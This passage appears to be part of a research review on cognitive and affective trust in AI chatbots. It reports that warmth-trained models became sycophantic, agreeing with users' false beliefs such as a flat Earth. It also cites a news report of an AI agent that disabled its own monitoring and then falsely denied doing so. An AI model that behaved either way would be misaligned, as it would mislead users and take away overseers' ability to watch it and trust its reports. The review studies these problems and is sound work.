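Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption of Recommendation Agents*, applied the distinction to recommendation agents like the one in Wang and Benbasat's experiment, calling affective trust "emotional trust". When customers thought an agent's recommendations were personalised, their cognitive and emotional trust in the agent both increased, and so did their intention to use it.

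Emotional trust mattered most when customers considered letting the agent make the whole decision. In that case, cognitive trust was linked to their intention to delegate only through emotional trust. When they considered using the agent as an aid and making the final choice themselves, cognitive trust was also directly linked to their intention. A shopper might consult an agent because she thinks it is competent, but let it buy a camera for her only if she also feels comfortable with that. Another possible reason is that the emotional trust questions were closer in meaning to the delegation question, since both concern how someone feels about giving up control.

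Affective trust means something different when the other party is a program. McAllister based it on care that each person believes the other returns, and three of the five statements in his questionnaire describe what "both" colleagues feel or do. A user can feel attached to a chatbot, but a researcher who asks whether both would feel a loss is also asking about the chatbot's feelings. Questionnaires about software therefore have to concentrate on the user's side of the relationship.

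The two kinds of trust may also affect different behaviour. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*, a study of trust between people, found that high cognitive trust could mostly make up for low affective trust when people decided whether to rely on someone, but not when they decided whether to disclose something. If the same is true of chatbots, a user might follow a chatbot's tax advice without feeling any warmth towards it, but tell it about his shame at losing his job only if he feels some. Experiments that measure only whether people take advice would then miss much of affective trust's effect.

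### Voice, warmth and the appearance of a mind

Many features can make a conversational system seem human without improving its answers. Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) studied one of these, voice, in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. They had 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 use a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in both speech and text. They then examined how people's tendency to see the system as human related to their trust in its information. There is some reason to expect an effect, because in research on self-driving cars, people trusted a car more when it had features such as a name, a gender and a voice, even though these did not affect how well it drove.

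In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions. A model's apparent warmth and cognitive empathy (the ability to understand another person's state of mind) predicted how much people trusted it, how close they felt to it and how useful they found it. Competence predicted every outcome except how human the model seemed.

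These links might mean that people think a warm chatbot is better at its job, or that a pleasant conversation raises every rating. Advice-taking is a useful check because someone can enjoy a conversation without changing an answer. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, reports such a check in the general knowledge experiment described earlier. Before or after the advice task, participants rated ChatGPT, the supposed source of the advice, from 1 to 100 on 20 mental capacities. Half concerned intelligence, such as memory and planning, and half experience, such as happiness and fear.

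Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Those who rated its intelligence higher took its advice more often. Among people who thought it had almost no capacity for experience, those who rated its intelligence 20 points higher accepted about six more of every 100 pieces of advice that contradicted them. Participants who gave it higher ratings for experience took slightly less advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional system as volatile or biased, and so as a poor source of facts.

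Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious reported more trust in it generally (a correlation of 0.25), but did not take its advice more often (−0.10). A researcher who had asked only the general question might have concluded that people rely more on a chatbot they believe is conscious. Answers to a question about trust in this particular task tracked advice-taking much more closely, with a correlation of 0.58. That is far above the average of 0.15 in Patton's review, perhaps because the question matched the behaviour so closely. Participants also answered it at the end of the experiment, so some may have judged their trust by how often they had just taken the advice.

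In the same study, people who more often used chatbots designed for friendship or romance, such as Replika and Character.AI, thought ChatGPT was more conscious but took less of its advice. For each step up an eight-step scale of how often they used such apps, their consciousness rating was about 4.5 points higher and their rate of advice-taking about 2.3 percentage points lower. The advice came under ChatGPT's name and concerned the populations of countries, so this result does not mean that they would ignore a companion chatbot they knew well. Colombatto and colleagues point out that a capacity for emotion might matter more than intelligence in advice about relationships or mental health.

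The experiment also doesn't establish causation, because it didn't vary how intelligent or emotional ChatGPT seemed. Marketing may be one way to vary these perceptions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that describing the models as companions influences which mental capacities people think they have. An experiment could describe the same chatbot as either a companion or a tool, then measure how much of its advice people take on factual and personal questions.

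### What happens when developers train for warmth

People might have good reason to trust a warm chatbot more if warm chatbots gave better answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found the opposite in five models. Their experiment had four steps:

1. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations with ChatGPT and had a language model rewrite each one in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same.
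2. They trained the five models, which ranged from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o, on the warmer replies.
3. They put the same questions to the original and warm versions. The questions had checkable answers and covered medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.
4. They asked the questions again with an added remark, such as that the user felt sad, believed a wrong answer, or both.

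The original models got between 4% and 35% of the plain questions wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made on average.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
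| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Researchers call this tendency to echo a user's opinion *sycophancy*. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the averages in the table are at or below the low end of that range, so the abstract suggests a larger typical effect than the main results do.

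Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused most of the problem. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, errors rose by at most three percentage points and fell by as much as 13. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, could also increase errors, though by less and not as consistently.

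A developer could easily miss the change, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on the knowledge test. The models had therefore not become less capable in general. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that they may have learned from human writing, in which people often soften the truth or avoid disagreement to protect a relationship.

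### Why warmth can mislead

Between people, warmth can be a sensible reason to trust advice, even if it is weak evidence of skill. A caring friend, for example, has a motive to check the tax rules before giving tax advice. Lee and See's affective route similarly lets people act on a feeling when they have no time to weigh the evidence. But a developer can train a chatbot to sound caring without giving it any equivalent of the friend's motive to check. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the same training made the models' replies warmer and less accurate, so anyone who chose between the two versions by warmth would have chosen the less accurate one.

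A chatbot's mistake is harder to notice when it matches what the user already believes. Suppose a man writes that he is feeling low and mentions his mistaken belief that all his redundancy pay is tax-free. A model trained to be warmer is more likely than the original model to tell him he is right. He may then feel understood, which raises his affective trust. He may also take the agreement as evidence that the chatbot knows about tax, which raises his cognitive trust. The error would then have raised both kinds of trust, and he would have no reason to look for it until the tax bill arrived.

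The experiment did not test this prediction about users. People rated how warm the replies seemed, but not whether they trusted or would follow them. It is also uncertain how common the problem is in products. The models all date from 2024, companies may use more sophisticated training, and messages that combine sadness with a factual question may be rare. On the other hand, companion apps may train their models on much more emotional conversations than the experiment did, and OpenAI has already reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of sycophancy.

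Warmth and accuracy need not conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though they leave open whether this would preserve both qualities. If it did, a warm tone would no longer suggest lower accuracy, but it would not suggest higher accuracy either, because users cannot tell from the tone which kind of training a developer used. Someone who mainly wants company may value warmth for its own sake, but it is dangerous to treat warmth as evidence that a model is right about tax, medicine or anything else with a right answer.

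### Two kinds of trust or one general liking

Distinguishing cognitive from affective trust adds little if people's ratings of a chatbot all reflect whether they like it. Researchers disagree about how useful the distinction is even for trust between people. Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, pooled 106 workplace studies. After adjustment for measurement error, the correlation between cognitive and affective trust was 0.77 when people rated leaders and 0.69 when they rated teams or coworkers. If both kinds of trust have roughly bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.77 means that about 22% of employees are above average on one and below average on the other, compared with 50% if the two were uncorrelated.

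The two kinds of trust also had similar links with everything else Legood and colleagues examined. For example, job performance had a correlation of 0.25 with affective trust in a leader and 0.22 with cognitive trust. The researchers concluded that the two are too similar to treat as distinct.

Some of the similarity may come from the questionnaire. Legood and colleagues asked 31 experts to classify McAllister's statements, which most of the studies used in some form. Only 43% of the experts' judgments on the five affective statements classed them as affective, while 23% classed them as cognitive and the remaining third as neither. The statement about feeling a loss was most often classed as affective, by 81% of experts. But most experts classed the statement about being able to talk freely about difficulties at work as neither. The high correlations therefore show that these questionnaires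 do a poor job of separating judgment from feeling, but they don't show that people fail to separate the two.

The evidence on AI is similarly mixed. In the interactions that Kadambi and colleagues analysed, warmth predicted how useful a model seemed, and competence predicted how close people felt to it. There should be less of this overlap if cognitive and affective trust were fully separate. Landrum and colleagues likewise found that people gave AI health advisers almost the same ratings for competence and benevolence. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models* presents a questionnaire that can be used as one overall score, though researchers can also use single answers to study particular dimensions. An overall score is convenient for comparing systems, but it would not distinguish someone who finds a chatbot caring and inaccurate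 from someone who finds it cold and accurate.

Colombatto and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a single general liking. If liking ChatGPT had raised all the ratings and also made people take its advice, ratings of both intelligence and experience should have predicted more advice-taking, but only those of intelligence did. However, these ratings measured beliefs about ChatGPT's mind, not trust in it. People may be unsettled by a chatbot they believe can feel happiness, or comforted by one they are sure feels nothing. The result shows that people's beliefs about AI have at least two parts with different links to behaviour, but it does not show that these parts are cognitive and affective trust.

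Whether people distinguish cognitive from affective trust may also depend on how long they have known the other party. Legood and colleagues describe a study of teams in which a model with one kind of trust fitted the answers better three weeks after the teams formed, but a model with two kinds fitted better five weeks later. If trust in chatbots develops in the same way, a single-session experiment may find only a general impression, even if people who have used a chatbot for months distinguish between its competence and its apparent care.

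A better test would change a chatbot's accuracy and its tone separately, and then measure both kinds of trust:

| Change to the chatbot | If there are two kinds of trust | If there is one general liking |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate answers, same tone | Cognitive trust rises more | Both rise about equally |
| Warmer tone, same answers | Affective trust rises more | Both rise about equally |

Some spillover would not rule out two kinds of trust, because McAllister expected each to be able to influence the other. Researchers would therefore compare the sizes of the two changes. They should also record whether people follow the chatbot's factual advice and how much they disclose to it, since the two kinds of trust may affect these differently. They would have to check the warmer version's replies carefully, because training or instructing a model to be friendlier might change its answers as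 well as its tone, and they could not then tell which change people had responded to.

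## How well the models fit generative AI

Chatbots differ from the pump in the milk plant in ways that matter for the older trust models. Suppose a bookseller uses one chatbot to write code for her shop's website, tell her whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and advise her on whether to lend her brother money.

### Five assumptions under strain

The older models assume, to varying degrees, that a system does one task, has a stable error rate, fails visibly, keeps the same design and has a known purpose. The bookseller's chatbot fits these assumptions poorly.

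Many people use the same chatbot for very different tasks. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US adults who used AI assistants. About 43% had different main assistants for different kinds of task, while 57% had the same one for every kind they reported. Lee and Moray's equation can model a user's trust in a chatbot's code or in its medical answers, but it doesn't specify how one affects the other. Lee and See's concept of functional specificity and Hoff and Bashir's concept of situational trust came closer to addressing this.

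Operators in the juice plant could learn what a 20% fault looked like, but a chatbot's error rate depends on what people ask, as the drug interaction tests by Blotske and colleagues showed. A chatbot's settings may matter too. In *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and a German university's own chatbot, both running GPT-4o, 50 questions that invite common misconceptions. ChatGPT answered 19 falsely and the university's chatbot 25. The difference could be due to chance, but users can't assume that two chatbots running the same model are equally accurate.

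Users also see some failures much more easily than others. If the bookseller's code is wrong, her checkout page may crash. If the answer about ibuprofen is wrong, she may blame a later rise in blood pressure on stress, and she may never learn whether the advice about her brother was good. Hannig and colleagues asked 116 people who regularly used both chatbots how often they noticed errors such as made-up facts. Average ratings were 3.23 out of 5 for the university's chatbot and 3.85 for ChatGPT, the opposite order from the test. The test was small and its questions were unlike most people's, so users may have been right about their own conversations. But only ChatGPT displayed a warning about mistakes under every chat, so users may have been less watchful with the university's chatbot.

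A chatbot's design can change while someone is still learning how far to trust it. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) lists at least 26 changes to ChatGPT and related products between October 2024 and September 2025, about one every two weeks. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and later retired it. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. The bookseller might get code from one model and advice about her brother from another.

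An update can also make a chatbot's behaviour worse in some respects. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, studied how chatbots respond when someone discloses suicidal thoughts and then declines a suggestion to seek help. Newer versions of the same chatbots were less persistent in suggesting help than older ones. Someone who had learned to trust an older version in such conversations would be relying on out-of-date experience when using a newer one.

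A pump's purpose is to move milk, but a general-purpose chatbot has no equally definite purpose, and its maker also has commercial aims. OpenAI has moved to include advertisements in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026), so a user might reasonably wonder whether a sponsor could influence a recommendation. AI agents raise a further problem. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent removed a program's monitoring and then falsely told its user that it had not. The designers' purpose was a poor guide to what this agent did, and a user who judged its integrity by its own account of its work would have been misled, whatever caused the false statement.

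### What each model predicts

Suppose the chatbot's code crashes the bookseller's checkout page. Then she asks it a medical question instead of one about code. An update gives the chatbot a warmer tone but leaves its answers the same. Finally, she reads that the company behind it has misled its customers.

Most of the models are older than chatbots like hers, so the entries below extend their reasoning to cases their authors did not discuss. A dash means the model gives no clear prediction.

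| Model | Visible error in the code | Change from code to medicine | Warmer tone, same answers | Bad news about the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir | Trust falls, most of all if errors seem random | Trust carries over if she sees one machine | No change | No change, unless she doubts what the chatbot is designed to do |
| Lee and Moray | Trust falls, then mostly recovers after a few good answers | She relies on it more if she is less confident about medicine than code | No change | No change |
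| Ability, benevolence and integrity | Perceived ability falls | She judges ability afresh; benevolence and integrity carry over | Perceived benevolence rises | Perceived integrity or benevolence falls, but not ability |
| Perfect automation schema | Trust falls sharply | Distrust carries over if she thinks the chatbot is broken | – | – |
| Technology acceptance with trust | Usefulness and trust fall, so she plans to use it less | Usefulness changes; trust in the company carries over | Little change | Trust falls, so she plans to use it less |
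| Lee and See | Trust falls, but less if she understands the cause | Trust carries over unless she trusts each function separately | Trust may rise through feeling | Trust falls if she doubts its purpose |
| Hoff and Bashir | Learned trust falls | Learned trust carries over, but the higher risk lowers situational trust | Trust rises if the answers seem better | Trust falls, but less than it would for a newcomer |
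| Cognitive and affective trust | Cognitive trust falls; affective trust may soften the loss | Cognitive trust changes; affective trust carries over | Affective trust rises | – |
| **Where they conflict** | **How far trust falls and how soon it recovers** | **Whether her opinion of its ability carries over** | **Whether trust changes at all** | **Whether trust changes at all** |

Evidence on tone favours models of trust that include feeling, since people tend to trust warmer chatbots more. The protests over GPT-4o also suggest that feeling matters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that the release of GPT-5 showed how much a chatbot's "personality" mattered to many users, and that OpenAI's chief executive then promised a version that behaved more like the old one. An equation with terms only for faults and performance could not explain this. However, the protesters wanted a familiar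 style back, and someone can miss a chatbot's style without trusting its answers about drugs.

### Whether trust carries over between tasks

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested the conflict over changes of task. In the study, 240 US adults worked with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time about grammar, 60% about travel plans and 90% about pictures. Everyone did all three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each. For each question, participants either let the AI answer or answered themselves. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of getting the next question right.

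Participants' estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. Those who finished one task with an estimate ten points higher began the next about three points higher. If the same holds for the bookseller, believing that the chatbot gets 90% of her code right rather than 60% would raise the accuracy she first expects on medical questions by about nine points.

This link could partly reflect general optimism about AI, because some people may give high estimates whatever they have seen. But the AI's actual accuracy in one task also predicted people's first estimates in the next, provided the analysis left out their final estimates from the earlier task. Optimism cannot easily explain that, because the researchers randomised the order of the tasks. It is unclear how much of the effect came from accuracy itself, because the AI was always best at pictures and worst at grammar, and something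 else about those tasks may have influenced people's expectations.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. A chatbot that writes excellent code is probably a recent and capable model, and such models tend to be better at other things too. The bookseller would be wrong to ignore this evidence completely or to treat it as proof that the chatbot knows about drugs. A three-point change for every ten points might be too much for some pairs of tasks and too little for others.

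Other evidence suggests that people do distinguish between tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 students used one AI agent for five tasks. Their average trust was between 3.85 and 3.95 for advice and other low-stakes work but only 3.10 for drafting an email, where they also wanted far more strongly than in the other tasks to approve what the agent did. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) likewise found that students trusted ChatGPT more to summarise than to find sources. Yet students who trusted it more with demanding or factual tasks also tended to trust it more overall.

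These results are compatible with carry-over. A person can expect more of a chatbot in every task because it did well in one, and still expect it to do some tasks better than others. The email result may also have little to do with expected accuracy, since an agent might write a perfect email that its user did not want to send. The researchers attribute the result to students' discomfort with actions they could not undo, which fits Hoff and Bashir's situational trust.

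People's choice of chatbots is weaker evidence. In Zou's survey, 33% of those who used AI for coding mainly used Claude for it, compared with 7% of all users across their tasks. This suggests that people match tools to tasks, but price, habit or an employer's choice could produce the same pattern. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that people typically keep two or three chatbots. Among the 45 Claude users in that survey, those who used more chatbots were less satisfied with Claude, so some may have been looking for a replacement rather than choosing a different chatbot for each task.

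On balance, trust in a system seems to carry over partly from one area to another. This fits poorly with a strict reading of the ability, benevolence and integrity model, which treats ability as specific to an area. It fits better with Lee and See's account, because they expected people to differ in how well they separate a system's functions. The effect may also last longer outside the laboratory. Participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could soon correct a mistaken first estimate, but the bookseller gets no such correction when she asks about ibuprofen.

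### How quickly people learn from errors

The same experiment bears on how sharply trust falls after a mistake. Biswas and colleagues compared people's estimates with Bayes' rule, a formula for how far a belief should move in response to new evidence. In their version, the change after each answer is:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers the person has seen so far. The strength of the starting belief, n, is expressed as a number of imagined earlier answers. Suppose the bookseller starts 70% confident in the chatbot's code, with n = 9, and the chatbot's first answer is wrong. Her confidence should change by (0 − 0.7) / (9 + 1), a fall of seven percentage points to 63%.

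Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. At their average rate, the bookseller's confidence would fall by less than four points, to about 66%. This is hard to reconcile with the perfect automation schema and fits better with Lee and Moray's finding that people carry much of their earlier trust forward.

However, the main analysis combined the effects of right and wrong answers, so errors may still have changed people's beliefs more than successes did. The researchers also estimated n by asking participants how their belief would change if the next answer were right or wrong. People probably answered these hypothetical questions imprecisely, which would make them look slower to learn than they were.

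The results also support Lee and Moray on self-confidence. The odds that participants let the AI answer rose by about 21% for each ten-point increase in their estimate of its accuracy and fell by about 14% for each ten-point increase in their self-confidence, when the analysis included both. These effects are close enough in size to be consistent with Lee and Moray's model, which subtracts self-confidence from trust.

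### Whether users separate the model from its maker

A chatbot may involve several organisations. At the university that Hannig and colleagues studied, OpenAI had developed the chatbot's default model, Microsoft hosted it in a Swedish data centre, and the university put it behind a page with its own name and colours. The 116 people who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT gave the university's chatbot an average trust rating of 3.60 out of 5 and ChatGPT 3.08, which suggests that they weren't judging only the model. They found the two about equally useful, with averages of 4.01 and 3.98.

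Nearly half of these people had at some point switched the university's chatbot to a different model, but the difference in trust was similar among those who never had. Privacy may explain some of this difference. The university kept people's chats out of model training, and users were much less worried about privacy with its chatbot (2.38 out of 5) than with ChatGPT (3.61). Some of their extra trust was therefore reasonable, because the organisation running a chatbot can protect or misuse what people type into it. The result shows that people's trust depended on more than the model, but it does not show that they confused the model with the university.

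The university's reputation is a less convincing explanation. If it had caused the difference, people who trusted the university more should have shown a wider gap between the two chatbots. Each extra point of trust in the university went with 0.27 points more trust in ChatGPT and 0.34 points more in the university's chatbot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who trusted the university more may have been more trusting in general. There was also no significant difference in trust between people who used only the university's chatbot and people who used only ChatGPT. Using both may have led people to notice the contrast, or those who chose to use both may have been unusual. A cleaner experiment would give two groups the same chatbot and change only the name displayed.

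Zou compared people who had used an assistant with people who had only heard of it. Among non-users, 54% placed ChatGPT among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 60% for Gemini and 41% for Claude. Among Claude users, 76% placed Claude in their top three, 35 percentage points more than among non-users. The equivalent gap for ChatGPT was 24 points. Zou concludes that the smaller companies earn trust through use, while OpenAI and Google probably benefit from being well known. This fits Hoff and Bashir's distinction between trust based on reputation and trust based on experience. But people are also more likely to try an assistant they already trust, which would produce a gap even if use had no effect on trust. Because participants ranked assistants by name, they may also have been judging the model, the company or both.

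Events in early 2026 came close to a natural test of how bad news about a provider affects users' trust. OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US military just after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the maker of Claude, for refusing to loosen its safeguards on military use. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* cites the analytics firm Sensor Tower's estimate that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that Claude became the most downloaded app in the country on the same day.

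The news concerned the company's conduct, not the quality of ChatGPT's answers. Models that include the provider's intentions or principles can account for the reaction, while Muir's competence-based account and Lee and Moray's equation cannot. But removing an app is not necessarily a sign of distrust, since someone might believe that ChatGPT gives excellent medical advice and still delete it in protest. The effect on overall use seems to have been limited. In Zou's survey that June, 86% of AI users had used ChatGPT in the past month, and it was the main assistant for 58%.

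These findings suggest that people take the organisation behind a chatbot into account but can judge the chatbot's usefulness separately. The evidence is too indirect to show whether bad news about a company makes people doubt its model's answers.

### Judging hidden qualities from cues

Two newer accounts focus on how people judge qualities they cannot observe. Liao and Sundar, in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, start with an AI model's actual ability, the intentions behind it and the soundness of its process. Users learn about these only through *trustworthiness cues*, which may come from the model's output, information about how it works or the design of the product.

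People can process a cue carefully or use a rule of thumb. If the chatbot lists sources for its answer about ibuprofen, the bookseller could read them, or she could conclude that the answer is probably right because it has sources. People are more likely to use a rule of thumb when they lack the time, knowledge or motivation to check. Rules of thumb are often sensible, but some have little basis, such as the assumption that a system must be capable because it can explain itself.

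Liao and Sundar call a cue *warranted* if the company uses it truthfully, it reflects a real quality of the model, and it leads the intended users to a well-calibrated judgment. A cue can meet the first two conditions but fail the third. For example, a company might truthfully advertise that its chatbot scored 95% on a coding test, and the bookseller might assume that the chatbot is as accurate about drugs.

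One proposal for discouraging deception is to use cues that cost a company something to produce, such as certification by an established review board. A company with a poor product would find these harder to fake than a friendly design. One drawback is that small companies with good products may be unable to afford them.

Language models easily produce fluent writing. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people use fluency and coherence as a primary shortcut when they decide whether to trust a chatbot. If so, this could be one reason trust carries over between tasks. The bookseller's chatbot writes equally smoothly about code, drugs and her brother, so she can't tell from its style where it is weak.

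Liao and Sundar limited their account to trust in the AI model, excluding trust in the company. For simplicity, they also assumed that a system has a single underlying model. The account is therefore easier to apply to a diagnostic app, their own example, than to a chatbot that can switch models during a conversation and whose maker is in the news.

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) include the company among a system's characteristics. In their *trustworthiness assessment model*, a system's actual trustworthiness is how well it meets a particular person's standards for a particular task, and its perceived trustworthiness is that person's estimate of this. The chatbot could be trustworthy for the bookseller but not for a bank's programmer, because the same code might not meet the programmer's standards.

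The researchers adapted the model from theories of how people judge each other's personalities. Someone who meets a talkative stranger in colourful clothes may conclude that he is an extravert, and may be right or wrong. Whether such a judgment is accurate depends on four conditions:

| Condition | Meaning | How it could fail for the bookseller |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The cue reflects the quality she wants to judge | She takes a friendly tone as a sign of medical knowledge |
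| Availability | She has access to the cue | The company has not published the chatbot's error rate on drug questions |
| Detection | She notices the cue | The answer cites an old guideline, and she overlooks the date |
| Utilisation | She interprets the cue correctly and gives it the right weight | One crash convinces her that all its code is bad |

The conditions help explain why her trust may be more accurate for some tasks than others. She can run the code, which gives her a relevant cue that is easy to notice. For the medical question, the best cues are probably missing or require knowledge she doesn't have. For the question about her brother, she may not be sure what counts as good advice.

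People also use *secondary cues*, Schlicker and colleagues' term for cues drawn from other people's assessments of the system, such as a coworker's recommendation, a safety certificate and, by extension, a critical news report. Secondary cues save effort, but they reflect someone else's standards. If a programmer recommends the chatbot because it writes good code, the bookseller learns little about its medical answers. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues applied the model to medical agents built on language models. People's assessments varied with their standards, their ideas about how such systems work and the cues they looked for. Third-party involvement in developing and testing the system was also crucial.

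The assessment model shares some weaknesses with Hoff and Bashir's layers. It does not specify how much weight people give each cue, so it cannot predict whether the bookseller will trust the chatbot more or less after a warm but mistaken answer. Researchers also have difficulty testing whether someone's judgment is accurate when actual trustworthiness depends on personal standards and nobody can measure it directly. Hannig and colleagues used the model to interpret their results but did not vary the cues one at a time, so their study does not show which ones people relied on.

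But unlike most of the older models, both accounts address what would make trust accurate as well as what would raise it. They also help show why updates are a problem. A test result, a certificate or a friend's recommendation may be much less relevant to the next version than to the one it describes. If the company replaces the model overnight, the bookseller may have the same cues in the morning, but some will describe a system she no longer uses.
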